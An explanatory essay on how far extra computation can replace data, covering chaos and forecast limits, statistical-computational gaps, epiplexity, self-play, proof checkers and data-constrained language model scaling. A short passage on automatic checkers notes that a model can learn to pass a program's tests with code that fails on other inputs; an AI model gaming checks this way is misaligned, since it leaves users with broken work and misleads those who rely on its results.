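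Machine-learned weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather that leave out small, fast movements of air. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such omissions in a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on versions of the data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals failed to learn how rapidly tiny errors grow in the full system, while those trained on every variable at the simulator's own time step reproduced rapid growth. The researchers conclude that no choice of network design or training objective can replace the missing information.

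The same networks forecast the slow variables about seven times worse when they had the complete data. Similarly, Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model with versions for different time steps, gave useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days ahead with one-hour steps. These results are compatible with the data processing inequality because an ideal reasoner could ignore unhelpful detail. A real network can make larger errors when it has to predict fast changes step by step.

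### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(E/e)

days, where e is the error in the starting state and E is the largest error the user can tolerate. With a doubling time of two days, starting measurements a thousand times better buy 2 × log₂(1000), or about 20 more days. A millionfold improvement buys 40.

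The two-day figure is only an illustration. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) reports the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's estimate that errors in the position and strength of large storm systems double about every three days. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would add about 30 days.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a system in which physics sets a minimum starting error. A ball bounces without friction between three disks with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in its path by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. Improving that precision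 a millionfold, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents any useful improvement beyond that. The geometry is simple and fully known, so greater intelligence would not help predict the path, except by designing better instruments.

For weather, Lorenz argued in 1969 that even the logarithmic formula is too generous, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Palmer illustrates this with a model that forecasts accurately for seven days. Halving the size of its grid cells exposes smaller movements, whose errors might double in half the time, so it adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings would extend the forecast only to

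7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on performance at some tasks, even for a mind with unlimited computing power. They accept that such a mind could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, as climatologists predict average July rainfall without knowing whether it will rain on the 14th. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but regard this as unsettled.

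Critics accept the limit on prediction but doubt that it limits what a superintelligence could do. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument would apply equally to humans, who manage to plan in a chaotic world, unless humans have already found nearly all the regularity there is. It also points out that people can sometimes control systems they cannot predict. For example, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a capable system would choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable things. Heninger's own account of pinball supports this, since professional players catch the ball with the flippers and avoid the chaotic parts of the table. The limit is therefore firm for long forecasts but much weaker for achieving goals. But controlling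 a system means acting on it, often while making new observations, which goes beyond analysing existing data.

### Testing the limit on weather forecasts

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit on weather forecasting with GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model. They repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts adjusted using 32 days of later weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill remained at 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the weather.

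A forecaster could not have done this at the time, because the method uses the future weather. Part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When the researchers put the same adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so almost all the benefit came from corrections specific to each day. Nobody has shown how to find those corrections from the observations available at the time.

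Vonich and Hakim think the best explanation of the results is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least a month and that small-scale errors affect them only weakly. The usual view, as Selz and Craig (2023) put it in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, is that the two-week limit is intrinsic and cannot be overcome. That view rests on the rapid growth of small errors, which machine-learned models fail to reproduce. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt the two-week limit, but does not show that forecasters could reach a month.

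### Recognising a limit

A learner whose error has stopped falling may have learned all it can from its data, or it may be using a poor method, like the laboratory that took the median. Vonich and Hakim found that ten times as many rounds of adjustment brought no appreciable improvement, but this shows a limit of their procedure with GraphCast, not necessarily a limit on how well the atmosphere can be predicted. The evidence that the data are exhausted is stronger if very different methods all stop at the same error, provided they do not share a weakness. Weather models with very different designs all miss the rapid growth of small errors, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the coarse data the models share.

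Researchers can find a noise floor by repeating a measurement under the same recorded conditions. If repeated readings scatter by 10 milligrams and they can already predict the next reading to within 10.05, better analysis can reduce the error by at most 0.05 milligrams. This works only when the measurement can be repeated, and it finds the floor only for the quantities recorded so far. It would not reveal that measuring draughts as well could lower the floor to 6 milligrams.

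To check whether data can settle a question about causes, the reasoner can work out what each rival explanation predicts. If any possible dataset has the same probability under every explanation, this proves that more data of the same kind will not help. If the calculation is too hard, the reasoner can simulate data from each explanation and see whether its analysis picks the right one. Failing this test is weaker evidence that the data cannot settle the question, because the analysis itself may be at fault.

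Weather forecasters estimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted by running many forecasts, typically 50, from slightly different starting states. Once these forecasts differ from each other as much as the weather on randomly chosen days at that time of year, they no longer provide specific information about the day in question. Palmer notes that the spread also shows when the weather is more or less predictable than usual. But if the model leaves out the rapid growth of small errors, its forecasts can stay close together for too long, making the weather seem predictable further ahead than it is.

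Apparent noise can also follow a rule that the reasoner lacks the computing power to find. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator passes practical tests for randomness, although a short program and a starting number determine every digit. A reasoner that cannot recover the starting number would mistake the sequence for irreducible noise, even though with more computation it could, in principle, predict every digit.

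## Problems in which computation replaces data

Computation can replace observations in problems other than pseudorandom sequences. In statistics, a slow search can find a pattern in a sample too small for any known fast method. In games and mathematics, where the rules are fully known, a computer can produce its own examples to learn from.

### A hundred variables among a million

Suppose a laboratory measures p = 1,000,000 variables in each blood sample and wants to find the k = 100 that one unknown influence affects. Each unaffected variable has a variance of 1. The influence moves its 100 variables together, so the right weighted combination of them has a variance of 2, while a combination of unaffected variables on the same scale has a variance of 1. Statisticians call this task *sparse principal component analysis*, or sparse PCA. Principal component analysis finds the combination of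 variables that varies most, and "sparse" means that the combination includes only a few variables.

One fast method measures the variance of each variable separately and keeps the 100 variables with the largest variances. If the influence acts equally on 100 variables, each has a variance of 1.01 instead of 1. With k affected variables, the excess is 1/k. The random error in a measured variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so the number needed to detect this excess grows with k².

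An exhaustive search tests every set of 100 variables together. The right set has a variance of 2, which is easy to see. The risk is that one of the many wrong sets looks equally good by chance. The number of samples that rules this out grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, just as 30 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of a billion hypotheses. With natural logarithms and no constant factors, the two requirements are:

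- exhaustive search: k log(p/k) = 100 × log(10,000) ≈ 920 samples
- known fast methods: k² = 10,000 samples

The difference between them is a *statistical-computational gap*, meaning that known fast algorithms need more data than would suffice with unlimited computation. To avoid collecting those 9,000 or so samples, the laboratory would have to search about 10⁴⁴² sets. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ sets a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

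These figures show only the rough size of the gap, because the formulas differ between papers. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2015) gives k log p samples for exhaustive search, or about 1,380 here, and k² for fast methods, or 10,000. Xu, Wang and Eldar (2025), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Energy Profile Dependent Sample Complexity*, give k² log p for the usual fast methods, or about 138,000. Fast methods therefore need about 7 to 100 times as many samples as exhaustive search, ignoring constants.

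The gap is also smaller when some variables matter more than others. Xu and colleagues devised a fast method that starts with the variable of largest variance and measures how strongly every other variable moves with it. It keeps the best two, finds the combination of them that varies most, uses that combination to choose the best three, and continues until it has k variables. If one variable carried half the strength of the pattern and the other 99 shared the rest equally, then by their formula the method would need about 1,380 samples, as few as exhaustive search needs, instead of 138,000. They note that uneven patterns are common in genomics, imaging and text, so the worst case probably overstates what a laboratory would gain from unlimited computation.

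### The price of each sample saved

Between the fast method and the full search lies a range of compromises, which Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019) describe in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*. Their algorithm searches for a small set of ℓ variables instead of all k at once:

1. Using half the samples, it tries every set of ℓ variables, with every choice of plus and minus signs, and picks the signed sum that varies most.
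2. Using the other half, it measures how strongly each of the million variables moves with that sum, and keeps those above a threshold.

The small set does not have to be entirely right. It only has to overlap with the pattern enough for the rest to show up in the second step. With ℓ = 1 the search amounts to ranking single variables by variance, and with ℓ = k it covers every possible pattern. The conditions in the paper imply that the number of samples needed falls in proportion to ℓ, roughly as k² log p / ℓ. For the laboratory's problem, again without constants, this gives:

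| Variables in each set (ℓ) | Sets to search | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 138,000 |
| 2 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 69,000 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 46,000 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁵³ | 13,800 |
| 100 | 10⁴⁴² | 1,380 |

The paper's guarantees have large constants, so the ratios matter more than the absolute numbers. Halving the samples makes the search 500,000 times larger, and cutting them to a third makes it about 170 billion times larger. A laboratory that began by searching single variables and then obtained a billion times as much computing power could use this algorithm to halve its samples, but not to cut them to a third.

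Prior knowledge reduces the number of samples needed here far more than brute-force computation does. Ordinary PCA, which ignores that the pattern is sparse (only a few variables belong to it), would need over a million samples at this signal strength, according to a threshold that Ding and colleagues quote. Fast methods that use the sparsity need tens or hundreds of thousands.

### A hidden rule and unreliable answers

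A second trade-off appears in a problem called *learning parity with noise*. For example, suppose a lamp is wired to an unknown subset of 100 switches. It should light only when an odd number of the switches in the subset are on, but in a quarter of trials it does the opposite. In each trial, the experimenter sets every switch at random and records whether the lamp lights. The task is to find the subset.

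If the lamp never made errors, slightly more than 100 trials would be enough, and a computer could find the subset at once by solving linear equations. With errors, each trial supplies about 0.19 bits of information. Identifying one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely subsets takes 100 bits, so about 530 trials are enough, or somewhat more for near certainty. But the obvious way to find the subset is to compare the trials with all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possibilities.

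The equations fail because solving them involves combining trials. To combine two trials, the experimenter notes which switches had different settings and whether the lamp's results differed. Without errors, the combined record is itself a valid trial. With an error rate of η, a combination of s trials is right with probability

½ + ½ × (1 − 2η)ˢ

With η = ¼, the combined result is correct 62.5% of the time for two trials and 50.05% for ten. Solving the equations for 100 switches requires combining dozens of trials, so the results are barely distinguishable from coin tosses.

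*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, gives a method that combines far fewer trials. It collects so many trials that large numbers agree by chance on a block of switches. Combining two such trials cancels the block. With blocks of 25 switches, three rounds cancel 75 of the 100. Each remaining record combines only eight trials, so it is right about 50.2% of the time. Some of these records have a single switch left, and a majority vote among roughly a million records with the same switch left shows whether that switch belongs to the subset.

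For the lamp, the simplest version of this method would use on the order of 10¹⁴ trials and 10¹⁷ steps of computation. A large computer could perform that many steps, but not the 10³⁰ comparisons. At a thousand trials a second, however, collecting the data would take thousands of years. Whether it is worth using more data to reduce computation depends on how quickly trials arrive.

Lyubashevsky later found a compromise, which *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) summarises. His method starts with only slightly more than n trials, where n is the number of switches, and makes the rest by combining them. The new trials contain more errors, so the computation takes longer. In the table, O(…) means "at most a constant times", and ε can be any fixed number above zero.

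| Method | Trials | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | O(n) | about 2ⁿ |
| Lyubashevsky | n¹⁺ᵉ, with e = ε | 2 to the power O(n/log log n) |
| Blum and colleagues | 2 to the power O(n/log n) | 2 to the power O(n/log n) |

A similar trade-off can arise even when the data contain no errors. Suppose a reliable lamp has 1,000 switches, of which only ten affect it. With about 1,000 trials, solving the equations quickly identifies those ten. About 100 trials would contain enough information, but the fastest method that *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) reports for so few trials would take on the order of 8 trillion steps.

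### Whether a fast method could close the gaps

Researchers conjecture that no fast method can match exhaustive search on these problems, but nobody has proved it. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains that an outright proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. With present tools, even a proof that P and NP differ would not prove the conjecture, because the usual theory of hard problems concerns the worst possible input, whereas a statistician needs a method that works on most random samples.

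The evidence for the conjecture is indirect, and part of it links sparse PCA to another problem, *planted clique*. The task in planted clique is to find a hidden group whose members are all connected to each other, in a network that otherwise connects each pair of people with probability one half. In a network of a million people, exhaustive search can find the group once it has more than about 40 members, while known fast methods need a group on the order of 1,000. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) shows that a fast method for detecting sparse patterns from too few samples would also solve cases of planted clique that researchers believe to be hard. Decades of work have produced no such method. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) still describes sparse PCA as having a gap.

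Other results prove that a whole family of algorithms fails. Wein's survey concentrates on algorithms that compute simple polynomials of the data, such as the number of triangles in a network. These algorithms include or imitate many of the best methods for these problems, so their failure on a problem suggests that solving it would take a major breakthrough. Wein still warns against overconfidence.

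Learning parity with noise is a good reason for his caution. Researchers have proved that algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages over single examples need exponential time on this problem, and *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) cites this as formal evidence of hardness. But Blum and colleagues found a method that takes slightly less than exponential time. The proof doesn't cover their method because it pairs up individual examples.

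Like people, a superintelligent system could not search 10⁴⁴² sets. It would have to discover a better algorithm, which no theorem rules out. The potential gain also depends on the field. According to Wein, gaps tend to disappear when the number of unknowns stays fixed while the sample grows, as when the laboratory weighs one object repeatedly. They arise when there are many unknowns relative to the amount of data, as in the search for a few relevant genes among thousands.

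### What a learner with limited computation can extract

The usual measures of information take no account of how hard the information is to extract. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that does. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a program that predicts the data, then the corrections needed wherever the data differ from what the program would lead the receiver to expect. A longer program is worthwhile if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

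length of P + average length of the corrections

The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with computing time T can extract. The length of the corrections is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount of information that still looks random to that learner. Both can change with T even though the data stay the same.

A pseudorandom generator shows the difference between time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. Suppose it stretches a random 256-bit starting number into a million binary digits. An observer with unlimited computation could try every starting number, so to that observer the output contains only 256 bits of information. If the generator is secure, a learner restricted to fast algorithms cannot predict the digits noticeably better than by guessing. For that learner, running the generator has created close to a million bits of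 time-bounded entropy, or apparent randomness, but almost no epiplexity, or structure to learn. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which is another unproved conjecture.

Other simple programs also create structure that a limited learner can use. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the results from random ones. With rule 54, they kept improving as computation increased, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short and take the same computation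 to run, so the computation used to generate a dataset is a poor guide to how much a learner can learn from it.

A learner may also need to learn less structure once it has enough computation. For rule 54, the researchers compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that could work through the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct models did better, apparently because they learned patterns, such as shapes that move along the row and collide, that substituted for the full calculation. Above a certain compute budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because these models had found the short rule itself.

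None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, the theorem that analysis cannot add information about the world to a dataset. The theorem defines information relative to an observer who already knows every logical consequence of what it has been told. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so such an observer already knows it and gains no information by computing further. A real player is uncertain about the move and can reduce that uncertainty by calculating. But the weight of the laboratory's object does not follow from any rules, so a million simulated weighings would reveal nothing about it beyond what the 100 real readings contain.

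Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness for a particular task. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games written either with the moves first or with the final position first. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and led the models to absorb more structure. These models were later much better than the moves-first models at judging who was ahead in a position, but only about as good at chess puzzles. The epiplexity estimates are approximate because the researchers use neural networks in place of an impossible search through all programs.

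### Games, proofs and automatic checkers

When a computer has the complete rules of a problem, it can generate examples and check them without collecting data. A program can play through all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and work out perfect play without using any records of human games. Chess has far too many possible games for this, so a program has to learn from a selection of them.

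AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, makes that selection through self-play. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The program then uses the rules to search ahead from each position, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. After playing both sides of a game to the end, the program trains the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the final result. The improved network makes the next search better. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero used no human games and started from short descriptions of the rules and training procedure, yet it reached superhuman strength and stored megabytes of information in its network. Training took thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips.

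Self-play works this well because the simulated game is identical to the real one. A program that learned to negotiate only by bargaining with copies of itself would become good at bargaining with them but might misjudge people, because no rulebook describes how people respond.

Mathematical proofs are a similar source of training data. A program called a proof checker can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. A model can attempt many proofs, and its developers can train it on the ones that pass. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Developers do the same with computer programs that must pass tests and with calculations whose answers they already know. The supply of new examples then depends mainly on computation.

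The method requires some initial success. If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one proof to learn from in 1,000 attempts. If its success rate is one in a trillion, it will almost never receive a reward to learn from. A yes-or-no verdict from the checker also supplies at most one bit of information, and only about 0.01 bits on average when one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A human-written proof shows every step, so it can teach a model that rarely succeeds much more than a verdict can, which makes human-written text especially useful at the start of training.

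A checker can also accept an answer that doesn't solve the intended problem. A proof checker can guarantee that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Tests for a computer program usually cover only some of the possible inputs, so a model can learn to pass them with a program that fails on others.

Progress on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers, shows that AI systems can improve without new measurements of the world. Early scores on Tier 4, its hardest level, were very low but have since risen greatly.

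This progress required no new observations or experiments, but it still relied on people's work. Large language models first learn from a vast body of human-written text, including textbooks, research papers and computer code. Mathematicians also wrote the FrontierMath problems and their reference answers. The scores do not separate the gains due to human-written text, training against checkers, and using more computation on each problem. They therefore support the claim that computation can replace new observations in mathematics, but not the stronger claim that a system could have reached this level from the axioms alone, as AlphaZero learned to play chess from only the rules.

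### Simulation in place of measurement

Physics also has rules, and many of them are known very precisely. In principle, a scientist could calculate the result of an experiment instead of performing it. The calculation can replace the experiment only if there is enough computing power to run it and the scientist knows the system's initial state.

The computation can be infeasible even for small systems. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of n particles with two possible states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes each. For 300 particles it is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A laboratory can still prepare a material with far more than 300 particles and measure its magnetism directly.

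Long processes cause a similar difficulty. A simulation of a protein typically advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) because the atoms vibrate so quickly. One millisecond of motion therefore takes 500 billion steps, and a computer that completed 1,000 steps a second would need about 16 years. An experiment on the real protein could be much quicker, even if preparing the sample and the instruments took months.

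Better methods can reduce these computational requirements, just as fast algorithms for sparse PCA avoid searching every set. Chemists rarely store all 2ⁿ numbers, because approximations that follow only the most important interactions are often accurate enough. But an approximation can fail on a new kind of material, and if an exact calculation is infeasible, measuring the material may be the only way to detect the failure. A more intelligent system could probably devise better approximations and judge more accurately when to trust them, which would reduce the number of measurements needed, though some might still be necessary.

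Even when the laws governing a system are known, predicting what it will do requires measuring its starting state, and faster computers do not remove that need. Astronomers know the laws that govern an asteroid's path, but to predict where a newly discovered one will go, they need six numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity. A single sighting through a telescope gives two angles, so they need at least three sightings, however much computing power they have. Likewise, a doctor who knew all of chemistry would still have to examine a patient to diagnose a disease.

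Finzi and colleagues suggest that synthetic data could in principle replace all natural data if a large enough computer could simulate the underlying processes precisely enough. This is plausible for learning what usually happens. A simulated atmosphere could teach a learner how storms form and how often they occur, even though chaos makes the atmosphere's exact state unpredictable far ahead. But the simulation could not predict whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow unless it started from measurements of today's atmosphere.

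## Language models trained on a fixed body of text

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Researchers measure its error as *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%. The loss cannot reach zero, because a writer could often have chosen a different word.

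Developers of language models depend on what people have already written, because they cannot generate human writing from known rules the way they can generate games of chess. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and the computation used for training quadruples. At those rates, five years would add 16% to the text and multiply the computation by about 1,000. Several groups have therefore measured how far extra computation can make up for a shortage of text.

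### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law for language models comes from researchers at DeepMind, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It takes its name from Chinchilla, a model they trained to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on, seeing each token once. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss due to the limited text. These two terms correspond to approximation error and estimation error in Bottou and Bousquet's sum. The fitted exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so doubling the number of parameters reduces A/Nᵃ by 21%, and doubling the number of tokens reduces B/Dᵇ by 18%.

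Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed computing budget, a larger model therefore has to train on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best compromise, which satisfies

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

A model is *compute-optimal* when making it 1% larger would reduce the loss as much as training it on 1% more text. For DeepMind's models, this meant about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, for example, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, far too few for their size. By the same law, the best amount of text grows as the computing budget to the power 0.55. If the budget quadruples every year, the text needed therefore grows by a factor of about 2.1 a year,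 while the text available on the web grows by a factor of 1.03.

### How much text a larger model can save

A developer who runs out of text can still build a larger model. The Chinchilla law limits how much text this can save:

1. In a compute-optimal model, the size term is b/a times the text term. The loss above E is therefore (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ.
2. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it trains on D′ tokens, its loss above E is B/D′ᵇ.
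3. Setting the two equal gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the result is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the text. The same calculation for finite models gives:

| Size of the model, compared with the compute-optimal one | Text needed for the same loss | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times less | 2.7 times more |
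| 100 times | 6.0 times less | 17 times more |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times less | 137 times more |
| Infinite | 8.5 times less | Infinite |

In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, claims that adding unlimited parameters would reduce the data a model needs by a factor of only about ten. He says that different constants would not change the nature of the result.

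The saving is finite whatever the constants, but its size depends heavily on them. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), fitted the law to a different collection of text, with both exponents equal to 0.353, which gives a saving of 7.1 times. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024 times. The saving also depends on how large the original model is relative to its text. Developers often train a small model on much more text than is compute-optimal, because small models cost less to run. If a model is ten times too small for its text, the formula implies that an infinitely large one could match it with about a fortieth of the text.

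### Where the formula fails

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla law predicts losses less accurately the further it extrapolates in compute, and an infinitely large model is the furthest possible extrapolation. The law's form is also a problem, because adding separate terms for model size and amount of text implies that the same extra text reduces the loss equally in a small model and a large one.

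In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million tokens. They let the models go through the text many times and tuned the training separately for each combination of model size and token count. Contrary to the law, larger models gained more from extra text. A small model lacks the capacity to learn everything in 100 million tokens, so another 300 million help it little, while a large model still has room to learn from them.

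They propose a formula in which size and text interact:

L = E + (A/Nʳ + B/Uˢ)^(α/r), with s = r/(1 + α)

U is the number of unique tokens, however often the model trains on each one, and r controls how abruptly the limiting factor shifts from the model's size to the amount of text. When both formulas were fitted to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used to predict the losses at 400 million, the new formula had a typical error of 0.006, against 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. It also fitted the measurements of Kim and colleagues much better. Patel's factor of ten is therefore a rough guide for ordinary training. It comes from applying a formula fitted to plentiful text where text is scarce, and it does not allow for repeated passes or better methods.

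### Repeating the text

The simplest way to use more computation on a fixed body of text is to train on it for several *epochs* (full passes). Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs worked nearly as well as training on fresh text, with further epochs helping less and less. In their formula, the loss never rises as epochs increase. Kim and colleagues found that it does eventually rise, because the model *overfits*, memorising details of its training text that do not help with new text. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting their formula.

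Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. They compared three recipes:

- In the standard recipe they tuned the number of epochs, the model size and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.
- In the regularised recipe they also tuned *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss kept falling as models grew, even at seven parameters per token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio.
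- In the ensemble recipe they trained several such models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

For the last two recipes, they fitted curves to the results to estimate the loss each would reach with unlimited computation. They also calculated each recipe's data-efficiency multiple relative to the standard recipe.

| Recipe | Lowest loss | Multiple reached by trained models | Multiple projected for unlimited computation |
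|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 (measured) | 1 | – |
| Regularised | 3.43 (projected) | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Regularised ensemble | 3.17 (projected) | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The standard recipe's 3.75 is the best result from tuning rather than a projected limit, because bigger models make that recipe worse. The measured multiple for ensembles, coincidentally also 3.75, comes from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The projected 5.17 is less certain because it is the limit of a curve that the researchers fitted to the limits of other curves.

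A modest fall in loss is equivalent to a large increase in text because loss falls slowly as text increases. The fitted curves have exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and level off near a loss of 1.9. The standard recipe is about 1.85 above its floor and the ensemble about 1.27. Raising the ratio of these gaps to the power 1/0.235 gives about 5, so the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the ensemble. Because the curves for all three recipes have nearly the same exponent and floor, Kim and colleagues predict that such multiples will persist with more text. They tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the most capable models train on thousands of times more.

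### Why the better methods work

Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero, much as the laboratory's prior pulled each estimated weight towards the batch average. A parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero. A pattern that recurs across many documents does this more often than a quirk of one document, so the model retains more of what will help it predict new text. It fits its training text less closely but predicts new text better.

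Xu and colleagues further improved their models by hiding random tokens in the input. The models trained on each passage twice, once complete and once with gaps, and had to predict the next token both times. The gaps make it harder to recognise a memorised passage by its exact wording. When added to strong weight decay, this method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

An ensemble helps because its members make different mistakes. For squared error the benefit is exact:

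error of the average = average error of the members − their disagreement

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The mean prediction, 10.5, has a squared error of 0.25. The difference, 6.25, is the models' disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of their predictions from the mean. Averaging removes only this part of the error, so a mistake that every model makes remains.

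Kim and colleagues found that the part of the loss that averaging could remove fell roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of models. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the projected limit for a single infinitely large model. One explanation they cite is that several clues in a passage may each be enough to predict the next word. A single model tends to rely on one of them, while an ensemble whose members rely on different clues can use them all. Large ensembles worked best when their members were overfitted by the usual standard, trained with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that worked best for a model used alone.

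*Distillation* trains a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. A teacher's output shows how plausible each possible word was, whereas ordinary text shows only the word its author chose. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate new text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single model on the mixture. The student was one-eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the student's size.

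A student model can outperform a teacher of the same size. In one experiment, a 300-million-parameter student taught by another 300-million-parameter model reached a loss close to 3.43, the value projected for an infinitely large model. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the teacher had extracted only part of the information in the 200 million training tokens.

### The price of a tenfold saving

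In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) combined these methods using less compute. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They did one or a few long training runs and saved a copy of the model every two epochs, rather than training each ensemble member from scratch as is usual. At the start of each two-epoch cycle, they raised the learning rate sharply to move the model away from its previous solution, then lowered it so that the model settled into a new one. After a warm-up, each copy also learned from the copy before it.

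They then weighted each copy using a small sample of text that no copy had trained on. They present this as a practical stand-in for the simplicity weighting in Solomonoff induction. Some of the most useful copies predicted poorly on their own but were right where the others were wrong.

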